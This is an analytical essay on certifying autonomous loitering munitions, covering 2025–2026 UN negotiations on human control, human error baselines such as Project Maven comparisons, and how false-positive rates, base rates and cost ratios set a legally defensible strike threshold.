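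The UN group's July 2026 draft called for human judgement and control, but also for testing in realistic conditions and adequately predictable and reliable identification of targets. The ICRC considered these additional requirements essential to making human control meaningful. The draft did not set a performance standard, because it gave no figure for adequate reliability.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini developed a more systematic version in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They ask whether the people involved can still prevent a malfunction from turning into an indiscriminate attack, bear criminal responsibility if something goes wrong, and, as moral agents, make the decisions that affect other people's lives and property. They reject a single level of control for every weapon and use.

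Their default is the strictest level of control, because nobody can be certain how autonomous weapons will behave. States could agree on a list of exceptions where less control would still allow people to do all three jobs. Air defence against missiles is an obvious candidate, and listing it would meet Singapore's objection. A weapon that isn't on the list stays under the strict rule, even if its owner is confident in it.

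Good test results could help justify an exception by reducing the uncertainty behind the default, but they wouldn't be enough on their own, because a low error rate doesn't make anyone responsible. For the loitering munition, the model would require a human to approve strikes until states agreed otherwise.

Requiring both safeguards makes the outcome worse where the machine does better without people, for example if an operator's delay lets a missile through or if tired operators approve strikes that the software alone would have rejected. A differentiated rule can exempt those cases, but only as fast as states can agree on them, and states have a poor record of agreeing quickly.

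### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 mandate

The GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025 said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure compliance with international law. It also forbade the use of weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The group had accepted this wording only provisionally, with no part final until the whole text was agreed. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states pressed at the group's March 2026 meeting for binding language that would apply human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle, and positions remained far apart.

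By the final session, the chair had proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement". Delegations argued about the change at length. Israel welcomed it because the old order suggested ongoing human control. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. The United Kingdom answered that armed forces use many kinds of control besides a person's direct intervention, including rules that govern both people and equipment. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to put "human" before both words. Norway called even the earlier phrase a major concession, but said it could accept the new order if the rest of the package preserved the substance.

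On 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft that omitted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that could not comply with the law. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland described the draft as a minimum basis for going further and warned against diluting it.

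The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. The UN's disarmament office lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). A week later, the chair presented the report and said it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and specified how people exercise them. The United Nations transcript of the chair's remarks also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

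Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood "control and human judgement" to create no new legal standard and to require no constant direct control over a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. Türkiye's interpretation doesn't bind other governments, but states agreed on the words more than on their meaning, and a state could join the consensus while believing that a decision before launch was enough.

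The report then went to the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the group worked. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

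But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

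Over the two years, the expert group can recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution from the previous month in which 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. That committee can pass resolutions by majority vote, but it can't bind the states that develop the weapons.

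## The human baseline

The choice of which people to test, and under what conditions, can decide whether the loitering munition may fly over the farming district.

### Which human

Suppose the army shows people recordings of 1,000 civilian vehicles and counts how many they mistake for armour. The munition's software makes 10 such mistakes. With the invented figures below, the munition passes or fails depending on what it is compared with.

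| Comparator | Errors per 1,000 civilian vehicles | Munition with 10 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average drone operator | 20 | Passes |
| Operator aided by software | 12 | Passes |
| Whole targeting team | 8 | Fails |
| Best operator | 5 | Fails |
| Reasonable commander | No figure exists | Undecided |

The average operator's error rate is easy to measure but can be a misleading baseline. If nine operators make 10 errors each and the tenth makes 110, the average is 20. A munition that makes 15 errors beats that average but does worse than nine of the ten people it would replace. The army could save more civilians by retraining the tenth operator than by replacing all ten.

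Using the best operator as the baseline sets a stricter standard, but no army can put its best operator on every shift. The top scorer among fifty people was probably also a little lucky, so testers would need to retest that person before using the score.

The reasonable commander is a legal standard and has no error rate. A panel of officers and lawyers could produce one by watching the recordings, without knowing what each vehicle was, and deciding when they would have attacked. But that would only measure the panel's own performance, without the pressure of combat. Counting only the mistakes that the panel considers unreasonable would also be wrong, since reasonable mistakes kill people too. The analyst Larry Lewis, writing for CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, makes a similar point about early self-driving cars. A study had found that they were five times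 as likely to crash as conventional cars, although they were never at fault.

Several people usually contribute to an air strike, and a team can do worse than its best member. On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts watching the same video elsewhere told the crew they saw children. The crew gave a more threatening description to the American troops on the ground, who never heard about the children and called in helicopters. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties, according to CNA. Testing only the analysts would have made this team look much safer than it was.

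Cummings's Technology and Society article describes a similar failure in 1994. American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters didn't know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. A test of how well pilots recognise helicopters would have covered only a few of those errors.

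Software can make a human operator better or worse. In April 2003, a Patriot air defence system in Iraq misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the launchers to their firing mode without examining the track, and the system fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. CNA notes that the operator had access to information identifying the jet as friendly. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* suggests a different kind of aid that might help more, software that watches the area around a target and alerts the operator when someone enters it.

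The best-known aid is Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017 and uses image recognition to find possible targets in drone and satellite imagery. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of the programme by the journalist Katrina Manson. One officer told her how he agreed with the software's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An operator who accepts everything has the same error rate as the software, so a munition carrying that software would match the operator. Operators who catch most of the software's mistakes will be hard for the munition to match.

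Comparing the munition with an aided operator is especially informative when both use the same recognition software, because the difference between their scores shows what the operator's approval adds. Supporters of a human control mandate who expect approval to protect civilians also need that measurement.

The fairest comparison is with the team that would otherwise carry out the mission, using the software it would actually have. The change in risk when the army removes that team from the decision is what matters for people on the road. The standard of a reasonable commander can still serve as a minimum, in case the team often attacks where careful reviewers would hold fire.

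### The same sensors, time and rules

Testers should give people and software the same images for the same length of time to find out which recognises vehicles better. To find out which would strike fewer civilians, they should let each work as it would on the mission. Certifiers mainly need the result of the second test, but the first helps to explain it.

If the munition's software processes raw sensor data while operators watch compressed video, a test of recognition partly measures the quality of the data link. An army that wants its munition to pass therefore has a reason to give the operators poorer video. But if the army has only that link in the field, a test of the whole mission should keep the compressed video, and testers should report that a better link might improve the operators' score.

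Time raises the same difficulty. The munition might have a tractor in view for six seconds as it flies past, while a drone crew can circle, zoom in and ask someone else. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, recommends this kind of patience to avoid misidentification. Limiting operators to six seconds per vehicle would take away one of their main advantages. But the Uruzgan crew had hours and still got it wrong, so testers can't assume that more time produces better decisions.

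Testers also need to give people and software the same rules of engagement, including what to do when unsure. An operator who holds fire when in doubt will strike fewer tractors by mistake but miss more tanks, so testers have to record both kinds of error.

American strikes in Somalia show how a change in the rules can make a before-and-after comparison unreliable. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate there. His investigation used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the numbers. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to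 79, and the number per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5.

But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so strikes there no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. Kraus also reports that the special operations troops there at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. The figures therefore can't show that Maven made targeting worse, though they do count against claims that it had already made targeting safer.

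### Mistakes made out of fear

On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw four people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and one of the people appeared to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass with metal sickles. CNA treats this as an honest error, which the laws of war distinguish from a crime.

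Someone could argue that a munition should have the same allowance. If it replaces frightened soldiers and makes fewer mistakes than they do, fewer civilians die, whatever caused the soldiers' mistakes. Heller imagines a recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has just seen a friend die and meets boys carrying realistic toy guns. He thinks such a soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

People excuse a frightened soldier because it is hard to think clearly while expecting to die. The excuse reduces the blame without making the harm acceptable. A munition can keep flying until it has a better view, and if it runs out of fuel, the army loses only a munition. Its performance standard therefore shouldn't allow for errors that soldiers make only because they are in danger.

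If a munition is protecting soldiers from a tank that is about to fire, waiting for a better view could get them killed, even though nobody is aboard the munition. The baseline should include errors that human crews make while defending others under the same pressure in that situation, but not when the munition is searching the farming district for armour that isn't threatening anyone yet.

According to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, misidentification in Afghanistan often happened when troops fired in self-defence because someone seemed hostile. If regulators included all those cases in the baseline, they would allow the munition too many errors.

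Remote crews are a better comparison, and they make serious mistakes without being in danger themselves. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an Afghan aid worker who was arriving by car at his family's home. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), co-written by the journalist Azmat Khan, describes how the Americans interpreted ordinary actions as signs of an attack plot by the Islamic State's local branch. The actions included loading a package gently, stopping at a Taliban checkpoint and shutting a gate.

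The Americans carried out the strike without Maven, and one member of the Maven team later claimed that the victims would have lived if the military had deployed its software on drone video sooner. That is possible, but the Americans' mistake was about what the man intended, and software that correctly labelled a car, a man and a package would have confirmed what they already saw.

### What the records can and can't measure

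Lewis attributed about half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. This is not an error rate, because he analysed only incidents in which forces had harmed civilians. Reliable counts of civilian casualties there began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

Misidentification's share of civilian deaths can rise even when nobody becomes worse at identifying people. Suppose misidentification kills 50 civilians and blasts aimed at real targets kill another 50. If better bombs halve the deaths from blasts, misidentification causes two thirds of the total instead of half. The United States had put considerable effort into reducing blast harm and less into preventing misidentification.

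Friendly fire is easier to count, since an army can find out afterwards where its own soldiers were. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%. This is again a share of the harm, so it would have been lower if Iraqi forces had inflicted more casualties, even with the same number of American mistakes.

The military's investigations may also miss errors. *“Mistakes” in War* examines more than 1,300 US assessments of alleged civilian harm in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, which Khan obtained through a lawsuit. It cites *The New York Times*' finding that misidentification played a part in only 4% of the cases the military considered credible, but was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites its reporters visited. Those sites weren't a random sample, so 17% isn't a reliable estimate either. Still, investigators who rely on the same video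 that misled the people who ordered the strike may well repeat their mistake.

One of those cases also shows how an early mistake can create false evidence. In November 2016, an American task force near Raqqa identified white bags in a compound as explosive material and struck a truck leaving it. The troops thought they saw a second explosion, took this as confirmation and got approval to strike three buildings. Analysts later found no second explosion and concluded that the supposed bomb factory was probably a cotton gin. A test that scores each image separately would miss this kind of error.

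The closest figure to an official rate comes from the coalition against the Islamic State, which said it had unintentionally killed 1,190 civilians in more than 32,000 air and artillery strikes since August 2014, according to Military Times. That is about 3.7 deaths per 100 strikes. Non-governmental organisations often report far more deaths, and the coalition's figure combines civilians who were misidentified as targets with those caught in a blast. It also covers only people whom the coalition attacked or who were near an attack, but the munition's test requires the number of civilian vehicles that operators examine for each one they wrongly select as a target.

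Laboratory studies can provide that missing number. In a shoot/don't-shoot experiment, participants see armed and unarmed figures and must quickly decide whether to fire. The experimenter knows which figures were armed, so can calculate the share of unarmed people whom participants shoot. Experimenters had similar control in the naval air defence experiment that Heller cites, although he uses it as evidence of biases, not of an error rate. But participants know that nobody will die, and they see far more threats per hour than most drone crews do. Their scores are useful for studying fatigue or training, but are weak evidence of how a crew would perform over the farming district.

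Personal accounts provide details that statistics leave out. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

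All his sources agreed, but they probably weren't independent, because people who have heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see enemy movement. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have helped. He still argues that machines can't replace human judgement in close ground combat, where a child by the road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. His experience is a better reason to test a person working with software than to test either alone. One mistaken shooting can't show whether machines will ever make such judgements well.

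### Project Maven against human analysts

In 2024, Bloomberg published a direct comparison between soldiers and Maven. According to Nordot's account of it, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. The software tested is now more than two years old.

The comparison also wouldn't have been enough for certification in 2024. It gives the share of tanks that soldiers and software identified correctly but not the share of tractors they mistook for tanks, so a system that called every vehicle a tank would score 100%. It doesn't show how long the soldiers had to look or how well they did in snow, either.

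Other accuracy figures for Maven are just as hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first version identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Yet Kraus writes that even after improvements in Somalia, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Both could be true, because software can find most of the vehicles in a video and still raise more false alarms than correct ones.

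Newer reports mostly measure speed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, claimed 20 people using Maven had matched or exceeded the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from 2003. This was a benchmark of efficiency. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models. If the same people must check five times as many targets, they have a fifth of the time for each one, so an old score for aided operators may no longer apply.

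NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models "to meet or exceed" human performance among Maven's achievements, but gives no figures. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from a think tank that wants faster adoption, calls the technology mature and criticises American agencies for still relying mainly on people to analyse imagery. It may be right that the software has improved a great deal since 2024, but a regulator would still need the performance scores.

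### Whether any armed force has a usable baseline

No armed force appears to have published a human baseline fit for certifying an autonomous weapon. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has come closest to the necessary procedure. It has created formal criteria for evaluating imagery models and accredited two, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. But accrediting a model doesn't measure how well the people it would replace perform, and imagery analysis is only part of deciding on an attack.

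In 2018, CNA urged governments to compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target. It added that if autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as a feasible precaution under Article 57. Armed forces have had many opportunities to collect the data on human performance needed for that comparison. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the Trump administration said that the United States had struck 11,000 targets in its war with Iran by the end of March 2026. The Pentagon was then investigating whether Maven had played a role in a strike on a girls' school that killed over 170 people.

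An army could build a reasonable baseline for the loitering munition in peacetime. It could drive tanks, tractors and buses around a training area and have regular drone teams work full shifts with their usual software, without telling them which vehicles were which. It would need to run enough trials to measure rare mistakes, and repeat the trials as the teams improved. After 2009, better guidance and training reduced the civilian casualties caused by the international force in Afghanistan, with no apparent harm to its missions. A munition that only matched the teams of 2008 would have been worse than the teams working a few years later.

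A baseline for attacks on people would be much harder to build. Actors can carry sickles or pretend to surrender, but they can't easily reproduce the fear and confusion of real civilians. Whitworth also said that telling combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data (Defense One, 2025). An army could therefore have a defensible human baseline for recognising tanks long before it had one for recognising combatants.

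## False positives, false negatives and where to set the threshold

An army that has tested its operators and its munition on the same vehicles still has to decide which mistakes to count and how much each one matters.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the farming district's roads in a day, and 50 of them are enemy tanks. The army launches enough munitions to attack everything that the munitions' software classifies as a target. One model of munition misses 20 tanks and attacks no civilian vehicles. Another finds all 50 tanks but also attacks 20 civilian vehicles. Both classify 980 vehicles correctly, so both are 98% accurate. A munition that never attacked anything would be 95% accurate.

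Testers need other measures to tell these munitions apart:

- Sensitivity is the share of tanks that the munition classifies as targets. It is 60% for the model that misses 20 tanks and 100% for the other.
- The false positive rate is the share of civilian vehicles that the munition classifies as targets. It is zero for the model that attacks no civilians and about 2.1% (20 in 950) for the other.
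- Precision is the share of the munition's chosen targets that really are tanks. It is 100% for the model that attacks no civilians and about 71% (50 in 70) for the other.

A farmer deciding whether to drive to market would care about the false positive rate, because it gives the average risk to a civilian vehicle on that road. An officer told that the munition has found a tank would care about precision, which is the probability that the target really is a tank.

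The false positive rate can still be misleading, because it averages over very different vehicles. Suppose 60 of the 950 civilian vehicles are excavators, and the munition mistakes 18 of them for tanks, along with one of the other 890 vehicles. The overall rate is 2%, but the rate for excavators is 30%. If a road-building project brings in another 100 excavators, the army will attack about 30 more civilian vehicles, even though the software hasn't changed. A certificate should therefore give a separate rate for each common type of vehicle.

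No list of types will be complete, though. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, the anthropologist Suchman (2016) points out that the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives engineers nothing to recognise. The law defines civilian objects in the same way. Testers can collect images of every tank the enemy owns, but a test on cars, buses and tractors won't show what the munition does when it encounters a beet harvester. Suchman also doubted that machines could make such distinctions at all. Unlike her point about the definition, that doubt depends partly on the technology of 2016.

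Sensitivity and the false positive rate both depend on the engagement cut-off. If engineers lower it, the munition attacks more tanks and more civilian vehicles. An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The table shows four points on an invented curve, again for 50 tanks and 950 civilian vehicles. The fractions are averages over many such days.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Precision |
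| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 98% | 6% | 49 | 57 | 46% |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 19 | 71% |
| High | 80% | 0.4% | 40 | 3.8 | 91% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.05% | 25 | 0.5 | 98% |

Changing the cut-off trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse. Reducing one without increasing the other takes better software, better sensors or more time to observe the target. A manufacturer can therefore make a mediocre munition look safe by testing it at a very high cut-off, and an army that finds it rejects too many real targets can lower the cut-off afterwards. A certificate guarantees very little unless it specifies the cut-off.

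The trade-off also makes it harder to compare the munition with human operators. Suppose operators find 90% of the tanks with a false positive rate of 2%, while the munition finds 70% with a rate of 1%. In the farming district, using the munition would spare nine or ten civilian vehicles and miss ten more tanks. If half the vehicles were tanks, it would spare five civilian vehicles and miss a hundred more tanks. Testers can make the comparison easier by asking operators how confident they are in each identification. These ratings produce a curve for the operators, so testers can compare how many tanks people and software find at the same false positive rate.

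### How the base rate changes the result

The munition at the medium cut-off has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. In the farming district, about 71% of the vehicles it classifies as targets are tanks. If the army sends it to a front line where 500 of every 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it will classify 475 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles as targets, and its precision will be about 98%. The software is equally good in both places, but the front line has a higher base rate, which is the share of lawful targets among everything the munition encounters.

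The base rate also falls as the army destroys tanks. Suppose only five tanks are left the next day among the usual 950 civilian vehicles. The munition will then attack about five tanks and 19 civilian vehicles, so its precision will be 20%. A test on a range with equal numbers of tanks and tractors wouldn't reveal this. The certified context should therefore include a minimum base rate, and the army would need a way to tell when the actual rate fell below it.

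These figures follow from Bayes' rule. A tank is 47.5 times as likely as a civilian vehicle to match the target profile (95% divided by 2%). Before a match, the odds that a vehicle in the district is a tank are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 47.5 gives odds of 2.5 to 1 after a match, or a probability of 71%.

The software's confidence figures can be wrong for the same reason. If engineers trained it on equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, it may treat every new vehicle as equally likely to be either. A reported confidence of 91% then means that the image is about 10 times as likely to come from a tank as from a civilian vehicle. But in the farming district the odds of a tank were 1 to 19 before the software saw the image, so the image raises them to about 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the local base rate, but somebody has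 to estimate it, and an officer who believes that the district is full of enemy tanks will estimate too high.

People make this kind of mistake too. In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed two homes in Mosul and killed four members of the Razzo family. The legal scholar Adil Haque discusses the strike in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. Drones had recorded 95 minutes of video over three days, showing unarmed men opening a gate for arriving vehicles. The coalition took this as a sign that the Islamic State was controlling access to the site, and it dismissed the absence of weapons because fighters often hid them. But a family would also open its gate for visitors. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a site is military should not change the odds that it is, but the coalition became more confident. The coalition's report is partly redacted, so it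 may have had better intelligence than the video.

### From the cost of mistakes to a cut-off

If someone can say how bad each kind of mistake is, the right cut-off follows. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a lawful target, taking the base rate into account. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here attacking a civilian vehicle, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here sparing a tank. If the munition attacks, there is a probability of 1 − p that the vehicle is civilian, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

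(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If attacking a civilian vehicle is 10 times as bad as sparing a tank, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 0.91. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is about 0.99.

The military law specialists Schmitt and Schauss (2019) propose nearly the same rule in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. They would allow an attack when the value of its desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a strike has the same chance of destroying its target whether that target is a tank or a tractor, that chance cancels out and the formula above remains. They also consider whether destroying the target would achieve what the commander wants. If the enemy has so many spare tanks that losing one matters only half as much, a cost ratio of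 10 to 1 becomes 20 to 1, and the cut-off rises to 0.95.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, since nobody can put exact numbers on the value of an attack. A commander can follow that advice, but someone has to set a munition's numerical cut-off before launch. Anyone who sets it at 0.8 accepts a ratio of 4 to 1, even if unintentionally.

The cut-off applies to each vehicle, whereas precision is an average over all the vehicles attacked. The high setting in the table therefore fails a ratio of 10 to 1 even though its precision is 91%. Compared with the very high setting, it adds 15 tanks and about 3.3 civilian vehicles, so only 82% of the extra attacks hit tanks. If sparing a tank carries a penalty of 1 point and attacking a civilian vehicle a penalty of 10, the total is about 30 points for the very high setting, 48 for the high setting and more than 190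 for the medium setting. Leaving every munition on the ground would total 50 points, so by the army's own valuation, a munition that finds 95% of the tanks would do much more harm than good in this district.

The formula also assumes that the munition must either attack now or leave the vehicle alone, but it can often circle and look again. Because of the duty to verify targets, it should do so when it can before applying the cut-off.

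### What the law says about doubt

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools. Neither article defines how much doubt triggers the presumption. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the diplomats who negotiated the Protocol debated this and left it unsettled. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that people were civilians until their status was otherwise established. They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to end the presumption when there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act.

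Governments have since read the rule in different ways, as Haque describes in Just Security. The Netherlands and Spain apply it to any doubt. Taken literally, that sets the cut-off at 1, so the munition could never attack. Schmitt and Schauss reply that states have always allowed some attacks despite doubt. France and the United Kingdom apply the rule only to substantial doubt, and say that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops. For the ICRC, the permissible level of doubt depends on the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do, which is close to the cost formula.

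The Pentagon's law of war manual rejected any presumption of civilian status until July 2023, when it was revised to include one. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a former adviser on targeting complained that doubt almost always exists and that lawyers couldn't tell commanders how much certainty would overcome the presumption. The Department of Defense partly addressed this concern when it announced the change, saying that commanders could still act on good-faith assessments of the available information. It is reasonable to require good faith from the officer who sets the munition's cut-off, but that requirement doesn't determine what the cut-off should be.

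The rule does exclude some thresholds. If a vehicle is as likely to be a bus as a tank, there is substantial doubt on any ordinary reading, so a cut-off near 0.5 would be very hard to defend, except perhaps when troops are in immediate danger.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* suggests a more cautious approach for people without uniforms. A weapon could treat them all as civilians until they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by pointing a rifle at friendly troops. Its software would then have to judge what someone is doing rather than who they are. That may be easier, though the software could still mistake a broom for a rifle.

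### Who decides how bad a mistake is

Engineers can measure how false positives trade off against false negatives as the threshold changes, but choosing a threshold also requires a moral judgement about how many missed tanks are as bad as one bus destroyed by mistake. Moral philosophers disagree about whether a ratio between the two errors is the right way to express that judgement.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects to setting the threshold only by weighing military harm against humanitarian harm. If sparing a tank were twice as bad as attacking a civilian vehicle, the formula would set the cut-off at a one-third probability that the vehicle is military, and the munition would attack vehicles that were twice as likely to be civilian as military. Haque thinks no target is valuable enough to justify this, so he requires attackers, at a minimum, to reasonably believe that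 the target is a combatant. Above that minimum, he lets the required certainty vary with the harm each error would cause, but he gives extra weight to the difference between killing innocent people and failing to save them. For a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, he normally requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

Haque's later version of the minimum, in his Just Security article, requires a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. The formula can't account for reliability. Software could report a probability of 0.93 after one blurred image or after a minute of clear video, and the munition would attack in both cases. A regulator could address this by also requiring a minimum viewing time or number of images.

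*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the threshold should be a preponderance of the evidence, and that once it is met, giving extra weight to killing over letting die counts the same consideration twice. But if preponderance means any probability above 0.5, nearly half the vehicles that barely meet the threshold could be civilian. The protection of people on the road would then depend almost entirely on how heavily false positives are weighted relative to false negatives.

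The philosopher Seth Lazar prefers decision theory to a fixed standard. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) argues that a threshold like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles when applied to decisions to kill. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* holds that the duty not to harm people is more demanding than the duty to help them, and that decision theory can include this difference in the values it assigns to outcomes, rather than simply counting lives. So even if attacking a bus and sparing a tank would each lead to two deaths, C_FP would be higher than C_FN, and the cut-off would be above 0.5.

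Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, also shows how to infer someone's values from the risks they take. Suppose a demolition worker destroys a building for profit despite an 80% chance that someone is inside. She then values avoiding that person's death at no more than 1.25 times the profit. If the chance had been 1%, one could infer only that she valued it at no more than 100 times the profit. Lazar concludes that killing an innocent person is a worse wrong the more likely it was when the killer acted. If he is right, C_FP isn't constant. Attacking a bus that had a 40% chance of being civilian is worse than attacking one that had a 1% chance, even though the passengers die either way. If a fixed value of C_FP were chosen with only the least risky mistakes in mind, the formula would set the cut-off too low.

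Haque and Lazar would both let the required certainty vary with the situation, which is hard to reconcile with a certificate that specifies a single threshold. As a practical compromise, the government could set a minimum threshold that commanders could raise but not lower. If nobody outside the manufacturer sets one, the army may end up using the manufacturer's default.

A government could still choose a bad threshold. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams and other mechanisms meant to limit civilian harm. A later government, or the same one in a difficult war, could lower the minimum just as easily.

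Requiring human control doesn't avoid the choice of a threshold, because a human operator also needs some level of confidence before approving a strike. American rules in Iraq and Afghanistan required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty. A 2013 policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required near certainty. Neither gave a figure, so two operators could follow the same rule and accept very different risks. A performance standard would at least make the accepted risk visible, though that may be one reason governments would be reluctant to publish the standard.

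### The cost of sparing a tank

Officers can fairly object that false negatives also kill people, including civilians, since a spared tank may shell a village an hour later. Suppose each civilian vehicle carries two people, and one in five spared tanks goes on to kill one person. Counting only lives, the ratio of harm from a false positive to harm from a false negative is 10 to 1, and the cut-off is 0.91. If each spared tank kills one person on average, the ratio drops to 2 to 1 and the cut-off to 0.67. Some of the diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I had a similar concern. They wanted to exempt objects near the front line from the civilian presumption because they thought soldiers wouldn't respect a rule that put them in too much danger.

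This argument is strongest when a tank is about to fire. It is weaker when the munition is searching roads far from any fighting, because the army can usually attack a spared tank later but can't undo an attack on a bus. A false negative then mostly means delay. How much a false negative matters can also change within hours. As Schmitt and Schauss note, an attack on forces retreating in disarray is usually worth less than one on forces engaged in fighting, so a cut-off that was sensible at launch may be too low by the afternoon.

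An army that wants a lower threshold should at least have evidence of what spared tanks go on to do. It could collect some by tracking vehicles that its munitions detected but did not attack. Without that evidence, it can justify almost any threshold by assuming that spared tanks would do enough harm.

### Error rates and total harm

A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per attack can still kill more civilians if the army attacks more often. If the error rate halves but the army carries out ten times as many attacks, there will be five times as many wrongful strikes.

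The number of vehicles a weapon examines matters in the same way. A drone crew that inspects 200 civilian vehicles a day with a false positive rate of 5% will wrongly select 10. Munitions that scan 10,000 civilian vehicles with a rate of 1% will wrongly select 100. The munitions' error rate is well below the human baseline, but they would do ten times the harm if the army attacked every vehicle selected.

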